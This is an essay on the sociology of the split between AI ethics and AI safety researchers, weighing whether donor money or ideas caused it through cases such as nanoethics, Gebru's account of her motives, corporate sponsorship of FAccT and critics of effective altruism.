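Governments paid for much of this research. The US National Science Foundation gave $14.3 million over five years to study nanotechnology's effects on society, according to Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006). Of this, Arizona State University received $6.2 million, the University of California, Santa Barbara $5 million, Harvard $1.7 million and the University of South Carolina $1.4 million. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Funding* puts combined US government spending on education and societal research at more than $220 million between 2005 and 2010, but doesn't say how much of this went to ethics.

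Publicly funded work still included speculation. David Guston, who led the Arizona centre, told Physics Today that a brain implant holding the entire Library of Congress would "soon" be possible. Scholars there were also to study more immediate problems, such as the toxicity of new materials.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute began with James Martin's money but also had public funding. Its first major project was a study of human enhancement for the European Union, according to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Sandberg, who worked there, recalls that in the early years its staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills. By 2010 they had decided that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than AI and other catastrophic risks, and most of them moved on. Nordmann's critics at Oxford had thus come to agree with him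 that enhancement was getting too much of their attention, though he would very likely have disapproved of their new focus too.

The same kinds of funder supported Nordmann. He developed his argument from a 2006 talk at a forum of another Oxford institute named after Martin. His *Philosophy of NanoTechnoScience* lists him at a German public university and at the University of South Carolina, one of the four that received the American grants. In a blog post, *Against nanoethics*, the physicist Richard Jones wrote that it was a pleasure to meet Nordmann at the first meeting of a European working group on the ethics of human enhancement. Nordmann opened by saying that he wasn't really in favour of studying the subject at all.

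### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache wrote one of the main replies. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Rebecca Roache* describes her as a James Martin Research Fellow at Bostrom's institute. She argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance, and that ethicists should concentrate on whatever matters most, regardless of how soon or likely it is. She added that a cost-benefit analysis can justify preparing for a very unlikely outcome if it would be terrible enough. This is close to the later argument for working on existential risk, and critics of arguments that rely on tiny probabilities would object to both for the same reasons.

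Others looked for a compromise. Armin Grunwald, who studies technology assessment, concluded that speculation has a place as long as people are clear about how little they know. He proposed calling it exploratory philosophy, because he did not think it counted as applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defended speculation as a way to bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss.

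In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) thought funders had created a "market" that philosophers were oversupplying with speculation about nanotechnology. By then nanoethics had its own journal and more than 100 papers and reports. Defenders of this work said it was better to raise a few irrelevant worries than to be caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores what else the same people could have studied. They also observed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical debate, because philosophers who discuss a technology's dangers make its power more believable. Critics of AI companies now say that warnings of extinction have the same effect.

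In 2025 the philosopher Seth Lazar returned to the dispute in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and partly sided with the critics. He accepted that many theorists of existential risk are technological determinists, who predict a machine's effects on society from the machine alone, an error Winner had warned against. But he pointed out that AI ethics researchers look ahead too. In his view, they exposed bias in machine learning early enough to prevent much of the discrimination it could have caused. He didn't measure how much they prevented, but he is right that they anticipated some harms. He suggested that ethicists study plausible extensions of current AI within current institutions, and he thought even AI that transforms society may fall within those limits.

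### How far the AI case is similar

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, applied Nordmann's argument directly to Bostrom and his followers, arguing that they treat an imagined superintelligence as a reason to redirect governments' limited attention. But Gleiberman also called effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and said its agenda served the financial interests of the technology billionaires who fund it. Nordmann had made the same objection to Bostrom without criticizing any donor. Critics can therefore object to the ideas without objecting to the funding, though by 2023 they often did both.

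The nanotechnology dispute was also much milder. Nordmann could be scathing, but he and his opponents published in the same journals and attended the same meetings, and few people outside universities noticed. Public funding is one possible reason. Another is that nanoethicists had no movement behind them, no fellows in the Senate and no open letter on the front pages. There were also few identifiable victims to neglect, since the main present worry was the toxicity of nanoparticles. An AI ethics researcher who had documented wrongful arrests had more reason to be angry about where attention was going.

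The technologies also developed differently. AI kept improving, but the most dramatic predictions about nanotechnology have not come true, so the two sides had little to keep fighting about. Their long, mild quarrel might have become bitter if self-copying machines had appeared in 2010.

### Can anyone still ask about the money?

Some scholars in these traditions would reject the question of whether money or ideas caused the rift. Sheila Jasanoff, who leads Harvard's programme on science, technology and society, argued in *States of Knowledge* (2004) that people make knowledge and social order together, a process she calls co-production. AI safety fits this description well. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays and became a donor. Donors paid for institutes, whose researchers produced new arguments that persuaded more donors. Governments then set up bodies such as AISI to test for dangers the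 researchers had described, which gave those dangers official recognition. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much of this was due to money and how much to ideas.

Still, people often investigate causes that feed each other. Poverty makes people ill and illness makes them poor, but an economist can give cash to some poor families and find out whether their health improves. We can ask similarly specific questions about the rift, such as whether Gebru would have written her Wired article if a public science agency had paid for the grants that Bankman-Fried funded, or whether critics would have answered the pause letter less angrily if no rich people had signed it. Jasanoff's idea makes such questions harder, because a different funder might have changed the ideas as well. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute studied human enhancement partly because the European Union would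 pay for it.

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor complained that scholars explained true beliefs by the evidence and looked for politics, religion or self-interest only when people were wrong. His symmetry principle requires the same kinds of explanation for true and false beliefs. Someone breaks this rule by saying that safety researchers fear extinction because Moskovitz pays them, while ethics researchers worry about discrimination because it is real.

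A symmetrical account would also examine what sustains the critics' beliefs. Bloor expected sociologists to examine their own beliefs in the same way, and called this reflexivity. Scholars in STS make their careers by finding politics in technology that others have missed, and a doctoral student who found none would have trouble publishing. A researcher at an institute funded by Ford or MacArthur who decided that extinction was the main problem might have trouble renewing a grant. Defenders of looking ahead have funders too. Lazar discloses that the Cosmos Institute and the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

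Symmetry means asking the same questions about both groups, but the answers can differ. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor to AI safety, and many researchers there depend on short grants, whereas a professor with a permanent post keeps her salary even if she displeases the Ford Foundation. Money may well explain more of what safety researchers study than of what their critics study, but someone would have to examine both groups to find out.

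Bloor also did not think that a belief must be false because it has social causes, an inference known as the genetic fallacy. But Bruno Latour, one of the best-known scholars in STS, worried in 2004 that people were dismissing climate science with arguments much like those of his own field.

### How critical is AI ethics?

Most of AI ethics has less to do with Haraway or Bloor than its best-known critics might suggest. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean et al., 2021) traces research on fair machine learning, one of the largest branches of AI ethics, to computer scientists who studied data mining. Lawyers joined them, arguing that biased systems could break discrimination law, and ProPublica's investigation of software that predicts reoffending brought much wider interest. A workshop on the subject grew into the FAccT conference.

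Much of this work is mathematical. Suppose software labels people as high-risk in two groups of 100:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who go on to reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders it labels high-risk | 30 | 12 |
| Others it labels high-risk | 20 | 8 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 40% (20 of 50) | 10% (8 of 80) |

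The software labels 60% of reoffenders in each group high-risk, and the label is equally reliable in both. But a person in group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label as such a person in the other group. Researchers have proved that an imperfect system cannot equalise all three of these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters most, and philosophers and lawyers have written a great deal about that choice. None of this work requires an opinion about AI safety.

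Other researchers combine technical methods with critical theory. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs. They drew on intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea that black women can face discrimination that affects neither black men nor white women. The worst system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no system misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing by gender or skin colour alone would have understated that gap. Gebru trained as an engineer and Mitchell is a computer scientist, so the leading critics did not mostly come from STS departments.

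Abeba Birhane and her colleagues examined the field more systematically in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022). They identified three main sources of its ideas: Western philosophy, mathematics and statistics, and critical studies of data and algorithms. They then read four years of papers from FAccT and AIES, checking whether each dealt with concrete uses or people's experiences and whether it named the groups at risk. They judged that most papers had commendable aims but treated harm to marginalised groups superficially. Birhane and her colleagues are critical scholars and set a demanding standard, but their result would still be surprising if AI ethics were a branch of activism.

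More recent figures suggest that this has not changed much. Silva and Oduro counted about 6% of ethics papers as focused on race in 2025, against 5% in 2020. A paper can be critical without being about race, so these counts understate the influence of critical theory. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that few ethics papers attack AI safety. Bo and colleagues surveyed safety and ethics researchers, including 32 technical researchers, 26 who study technology and society together, 25 in governance and ten who work on moral questions. The technical researchers tended to value studies of human beings less and to collaborate less across disciplines, so some of the differences that people attribute to the rift with AI safety may also exist within AI ethics.

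Critical scholars have also complained about their own technical colleagues. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) reports that critics accuse researchers in fair machine learning of a "mathiness" that makes them insensitive to social context. This resembles both Agre's complaint about AI and what ethics researchers say about alignment. But the complaint did not split the field. Andrus and colleagues say its researchers engage actively with criticism from STS and are increasingly willing to discuss cases where nobody should use the technology at all, such as facial recognition by the police. Both sides already agreed that injustice was the problem, though they disagreed about whether equations could capture it.

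## Would other funding have prevented the rift?

Cases where the effects of AI safety's funding can be separated from those of its ideas give some indication of what would have happened if public agencies or old foundations had paid for it on the same scale, though nobody can test this directly. Some critics encountered the ideas before there was much money behind them. AI ethics researchers have themselves taken money from companies they distrust. People who share AI safety's fear of extinction have objected to its donors, and so have people who want less regulation of AI.

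### Gebru's account of her motives

At a Truthdig event on July 28, 2023, Gebru recalled that she had disliked effective altruism when she first heard of it more than ten years earlier, and had found the argument about a minute chance of extinction ridiculous. The person who explained that argument to her had been to an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel gave the keynote. According to this person, Thiel said that people who wanted to save the world had to work on AI.

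She did not campaign against it then because the people who believed it were easy to avoid. She told the Truthdig audience that many AI researchers laughed at Musk when he compared AI to the devil. She wanted to "make a statement" once the believers were at the forefront of "all of the funding" and of the companies building large models.

On this account, the ideas caused her disagreement and the money turned it into hostility. The dates roughly fit. AI safety had very little money in 2013. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) counted $196 million that Open Philanthropy had granted for work on AI risks by December 2021, though not all of that work was about extinction.

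But her earliest memory involves money as well as ideas. The man recommending AI as a cause was a billionaire who had already given money to Yudkowsky's institute. Effective altruism is also partly an idea about how people with money should spend it. Still, she says she disliked the movement before she heard about Thiel, and she called the argument about tiny probabilities ridiculous.

Hindsight is a bigger problem, but two later events help a little. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, she was so angry that she wrote herself a letter about it. She remembered objecting to "Saviorism" by a very homogeneous group of people. Musk and Thiel had just helped pledge $1 billion, so she was reacting to a large sum and an idea she disliked at the same time. She kept her anger private, though she was a doctoral student then and had more to lose by speaking out.

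Then in January 2022 she criticised longtermism and AI safety in a series of Twitter posts that quoted an essay by Torres. An idea prompted her criticism on this occasion, because the posts followed an argument about whether people should compare sentient AI to disabled people. She was already attacking the field in public when its most notorious donor, the FTX Future Fund, opened the following month.

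Other things besides money had also changed since 2013. AI had become much more capable, and people with the beliefs she disliked were running some of the leading companies. Google had forced her out, and she now had her own institute, which left her freer to speak. Her phrase about the funding is also an exaggeration, since Microsoft and Google were spending far more on AI than any effective altruist.

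Gebru's account makes more sense if "funding" stands for influence. She became hostile when people whose ideas she already disliked gained power over her field, and donors were one source of that power. If the National Science Foundation (NSF) had given AI safety as much as Open Philanthropy did, she could not have complained about billionaires. But she might have found AI safety even harder to avoid, because far more academics depend on the NSF than on Moskovitz.

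Her remarks about Hinton and Bengio also suggest that ideas mattered more than donors. She said neither had belonged to the movement. She attributed Bengio's change of mind to talking with Tegmark, and Hinton's to a former student who had co-founded OpenAI. She called such beliefs a "secular religion", but did not accuse either man of changing his views for money.

Gebru is only one critic, and others, such as Crawford and Nordmann, went public years before she did.

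### Company money in AI ethics

AI ethics researchers have also faced suspect funding for ideas they like, since technology companies have paid for much of their field. Simonite's 2021 article for Wired describes the video meeting in which a Google executive ordered Gebru to retract her paper on language models. Google had been paying for research she believed in but still wanted to decide what she could publish.

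Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies with tobacco companies, which for decades paid for research that drew attention away from the dangers of smoking. They looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 49 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, they could determine the funding of 33:

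| Professors with known funding | Direct funding from a big technology company | Any financial tie, including past jobs and student fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 52% | 84% |
| At least one AI ethics paper | 58% | 97% |

The 97% figure is 32 of 33 people. If none of the 16 others had any tie, the true share would be 65%. By the same counts, 58% of professors working on any kind of AI had direct funding, so companies do not seem to have singled out the ethicists.

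Abdalla and Abdalla wanted universities to discuss limits on such funding, and they doubted that disclosure was enough. But they stressed that they were not questioning anyone's integrity, and that most academics were "well-intentioned and skilled". In their view, a company can influence researchers without anyone intending it, because people who need grants learn what the company likes.

Whittaker is a better test, because she has attacked AI safety as well. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argued that the industry's dominance of AI research puts its critics in a "treacherous position", whether or not they work at universities. In her view, the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, so anyone who wants to do such research depends on those companies. She treated researchers who rely on industry money as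 being in a difficult situation.

Whittaker was much less sympathetic to people who warn of extinction. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, summarises an interview in which she kept returning to surveillance by companies and to the contrast between marginalised people suffering now and powerful people who might suffer later. She is equally suspicious of corporate power in both cases, but seems more sympathetic to the ethics researchers because she thinks they are working on real problems.

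### The dispute over FAccT's sponsors

The argument about company money has been most heated at the FAccT conference. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) lists Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI among the conference's 2021 sponsors, alongside the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, sponsored it in 2019. Schmidt was later an early investor in Anthropic, so AI ethics and AI safety have sometimes had the same backers.

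Young and colleagues gave the example of a paper the conference published in 2021, an audit of hiring software made by Pymetrics. Pymetrics had paid the university team and set the limits of the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors were Pymetrics employees, including its chief executive. The paper disclosed all this. But Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited", and Young and colleagues thought the conference had helped make that claim believable.

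Young and colleagues harshly criticized FAccT, arguing that taking part in it strengthens the companies' power, which comes close to attacking the conference's legitimacy. This is some evidence that suspect money can provoke hostility even when people share most of their ideas. But Young and colleagues published their criticism at FAccT itself, and they wanted the conference to continue. They wanted it to support a register of research funding, bring in many more activists and make room for open conflict.

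In 2021 the conference suspended Google's sponsorship after Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell, but DeepMind, owned by the same parent company, remained a sponsor.

More recent evidence suggests that many members put up with the money. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, recall that someone at the 2025 conference's town hall meeting criticised corporate funding and got a standing ovation. They then ran an anonymous online poll in which 128 people took part:

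| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT should not be sponsored by big corporates | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| FAccT should take industry funding, but only the minimum it needs | 38% | 28% | 35% |
| FAccT should cut its reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% | 25% |

The voters were volunteers, equal in number to about 6.5% of the conference's Slack channel members, and some didn't vote on every statement. Still, the ovation seems to have given a misleading impression of what members thought. Dudy and colleagues used computing time that Google provided.

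So AI ethics researchers can distrust a donor, argue about it for years and remain in one field. They may stay together because they agree on the ideas, or because they benefit from the donor's money, which helps their students and colleagues attend, whereas AI safety's money mostly benefits other people. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right. If it is the second, critics would have been friendlier to AI safety's donors had those donors also funded AI ethics.

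### Foundation money

Gebru founded DAIR to be independent of technology companies. It opened in December 2021 with $3.7 million in grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Soros is a living billionaire, and Mitch Kapor made his fortune in software. The Ford Foundation (2023) published a video in which one of its executives, Hilary Pennington, interviews Gebru for a series on social justice leaders.

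Some activists on the left object to foundations too. The feminist group INCITE! published *The Revolution Will Not Be Funded* in 2007, after the Ford Foundation withdrew a $100,000 grant over the group's support for Palestinians. Gebru may share some of their doubts and still take the money, because an institute has to pay its staff. But if a donor's wealth were enough to discredit research, it would discredit her own research too.

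She could reply that the Ford family no longer runs the Ford Foundation, and that none of DAIR's donors has a theory about saving humanity that it expects DAIR's researchers to develop. That distinction is reasonable, but it is mostly about what donors want, which makes her objection to the money partly an objection to ideas. It also implies that she would object to money from a public agency whose officials agreed with Bostrom.

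### Critics who share the fear of extinction

Cremer and Kemp took existential risk seriously but still objected to AI safety's donors, so contempt for the idea cannot be the only reason for objecting. When they wrote *Democratising Risk*, Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at a centre in Cambridge that Tallinn had co-founded. They called academic attention to human extinction "commendable and overdue".

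Cremer and Kemp objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach. It combines the beliefs that enhanced descendants could live far better lives than ours, that the best future contains as many happy lives as possible, and that we have an overwhelming duty to bring such a future about. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, a judgment few people would share.

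Cremer and Kemp also thought the approach could justify dangerous policies. Bostrom had imagined a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can stop anybody who tries to build a doomsday weapon. Cremer and Kemp feared that governments would use the threat of extinction as an excuse for emergency powers. They asked why researchers so rarely proposed stopping a dangerous technology. They also warned that a field "will end up writing science fiction" if it looks for one hazard that could kill everyone.

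Only a small part of Cremer and Kemp's paper is about donors. A footnote lists some of the gifts, including more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy for Bostrom's institute and $55 million to found a security think tank in Washington. Cremer and Kemp complained that rich donors often also had advisory posts, and said it was "highly risky" to give a tiny minority so much influence over humanity's fate. In a later book version (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), they also called the approach undemocratic because it suits elites who are adding to the risk.

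Their main proposal was to make the field more democratic, not to change its donors. They wanted citizens' assemblies to judge the field's proposals, and they wanted its researchers to have more varied values and backgrounds. A government grant to the same Oxford philosophers would have done little to meet these demands.

Their paper is severe but not hostile, since they wanted to improve the field. A shared fear of extinction may have kept the dispute friendly. But they also had careers in the field and worried about losing its funding, which gave them a reason to be polite that Gebru did not have. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, responded by offering to fund more criticism. After FTX collapsed, Cremer wrote a much angrier essay for Vox about how the movement's leaders had ignored warnings. In her case, a financial scandal seems to have made the disagreement worse.

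### The same complaint from opponents of regulation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, has almost nothing in common with Gebru politically. He wants light regulation and has campaigned against "woke AI", but he makes a similar complaint about AI safety. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". About a month later he blamed Americans' low opinion of AI on propaganda funded by effective altruist billionaires. The summary of Gebru's October 2026 interview also includes the accusation that AI companies are using a ploy for regulatory capture.

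AI ethics researchers and opponents of regulation agree on little, but both object to these donors. That doesn't show that the donors are the problem, because opponents of regulation also attack people whom these donors don't support. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen wrote that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers were all paid to be doomers. He evidently saw little difference between researchers funded by MacArthur and those funded by Moskovitz.

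Public funding has not prevented such attacks either. In 2025, the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute. Senator Ted Cruz published a list of more than 3,400 National Science Foundation grants that he considered left-wing propaganda. If the government had funded the AI safety field, fewer of its critics would have been people who dislike billionaires, and more would have been people who dislike government spending.

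Opponents of AI regulation do not object to rich donors in general. Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It has since campaigned against candidates who favour state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. People who approve of one of these groups and denounce the other are objecting to what the money is for.

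Ethics researchers are less open to this charge, because they have far less money than the people they criticise. But Sacks's example shows that anyone who dislikes AI safety's goals can use its donors as an argument against it. A critic's complaint about Moskovitz is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that he caused the critic's hostility.

### Comparing the cases with the four imagined histories

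Each of these cases resembles one of the four imagined histories, though never exactly.

| Imagined history | Nearest real cases | How critics responded |
|---|---|---|
| Same ideas, other donors | The philosophy of nanotechnology, Britain's AI Security Institute, Hinton and Bengio | Objected to the ideas, usually politely, but angrily in Hinton's case |
| Same ideas, no money | AI safety before about 2015 | Mostly laughed at the ideas or ignored them |
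| Same donors, other ideas | Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform, OpenAI's sponsorship of FAccT | Mostly accepted the money, and sometimes asked for rules about it |
| Both fields equally funded | None | Unknown |

The grants for criminal justice reform are the best evidence against blaming the donors alone. Between 2015 and 2021, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave well over $100 million to the cause, which is very important to people who study biased policing. If these donors provoked hostility no matter what they funded, we would expect ethics researchers to have attacked those grants too, but no well-known one seems to have done so. This evidence is imperfect because the grants did not affect anyone's standing in AI and few AI researchers would have heard of them.

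Britain's AI Security Institute works on AI safety's ideas with taxpayers' money, so it offers a test of whether other funding would have prevented the rift. In February 2025 the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name and said it would not focus on bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies how AI affects society, said it was deeply concerned. Public funding did not remove the complaint that AI safety neglects present harms, but the complaint was civil. Some of the institute's staff had come from organisations that AI safety donors supported, so this case does not fully separate the effect of the money from the effect of the ideas.

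These results count against the explanation that ideas alone caused the rift. If they had, hostility should have appeared wherever the ideas did, but philosophers of nanotechnology argued for years with little hostility, and the British case was mild. The explanation that requires both these donors and these ideas fits the evidence better, but it doesn't easily account for the anger at Hinton, who did not owe his career to AI safety donors.

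Critics may become hostile when people whose ideas they already dislike gain influence over AI. This third possibility fits the cases better than either of the others. Nanotechnology's enthusiasts never had much influence over Nordmann's career, whereas Hinton had a great deal of influence over public opinion in 2023. Gebru's account also fits. If this is right, changing the donors would have prevented hostility only if it had also reduced AI safety's influence.

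### Would they still have disagreed?

Ethics and safety researchers would almost certainly have disagreed even if other donors had paid for the same ideas. Crawford and Nordmann raised the main objections when AI safety had little or no money. Cremer and Kemp rejected many of the field's ideas from inside it.

A different donor might not have paid for the same ideas. Reviewers at a science agency would probably have turned down a proposal about trillions of digital people and funded one about making robots fail safely. After 20 years of such choices, AI safety might have become an ordinary branch of engineering that hardly anyone in AI ethics would object to. Even then, some people would still have worried about extinction, as Yudkowsky did before he had any large donors, but AI ethics researchers would have had fewer of them to disagree with.

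### Would they still have worked apart?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers probably would have separated under other funders too, but to a lesser extent, since most of the reasons they separated do not depend on who pays. Many ethics researchers also work apart from one another, as the co-authorship studies found, although they often share funders.

There is a good argument that other funding would have made a large difference. Private donors let AI safety researchers build their own institutes, training programmes and career ladder outside universities. With public grants, more of them would have needed academic jobs and submitted papers to ordinary conferences, where ethics researchers would have reviewed some of their work. Public funders can also pay for mixed teams, as the American government did when it put social scientists to work on nanotechnology.

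Meeting does seem to help. *What the FAccT?*, an account of the conference in Rio, describes a week in a hotel with people whose views were hard to reconcile. During that week the author had probably their longest conversation yet with someone from AI safety, and "found [it] really informative". But one friendly conversation is weak evidence, and AI ethics researchers had been in university computer science departments for years without persuading most engineers there to use their methods, so shared buildings would not have ended the separation.

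### Would they still have been hostile?

Some hostility would probably have developed even with other funding, though later or with less bitterness. By the spring of 2023, ChatGPT had started a widespread public argument about AI. Warnings about extinction were going to get a lot of attention, and people who had spent years documenting wrongful arrests were going to resent that attention, whoever had funded the warnings.

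Other donors would have removed some of the worst provocations. Ethics researchers could not have pointed to Bankman-Fried's fraud or suspected Musk of paying for a pause that would help his own company. They would also have had less reason to think that donors could buy the field's support. These grievances made it easier to attack the motives of people in AI safety, which people find hard to forgive.

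The case for a much bigger effect rests on Anthropic. AI safety donors bought shares in Anthropic and took a seat on OpenAI's board, which a science agency would not normally do. As a result, the people warning about dangerous AI became partly responsible for building it. Gebru complained about their money for Anthropic in Wired and at the Truthdig event. With public funding, AI safety might have been a field of academics who criticised the companies from outside, much as she does. She might then have thought them eccentric but left them alone, as she had in 2013.

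That could well be true of Gebru, but it is less convincing for the field as a whole. Microsoft and Google would have built large models anyway, and Anthropic's founders could have looked for ordinary investors, as they later did very successfully. Some of the people running those companies would still have warned that AI might kill everyone while selling it. Critics would still have suspected that the warnings were advertising, and would probably have blamed the academics whose arguments the companies were using.
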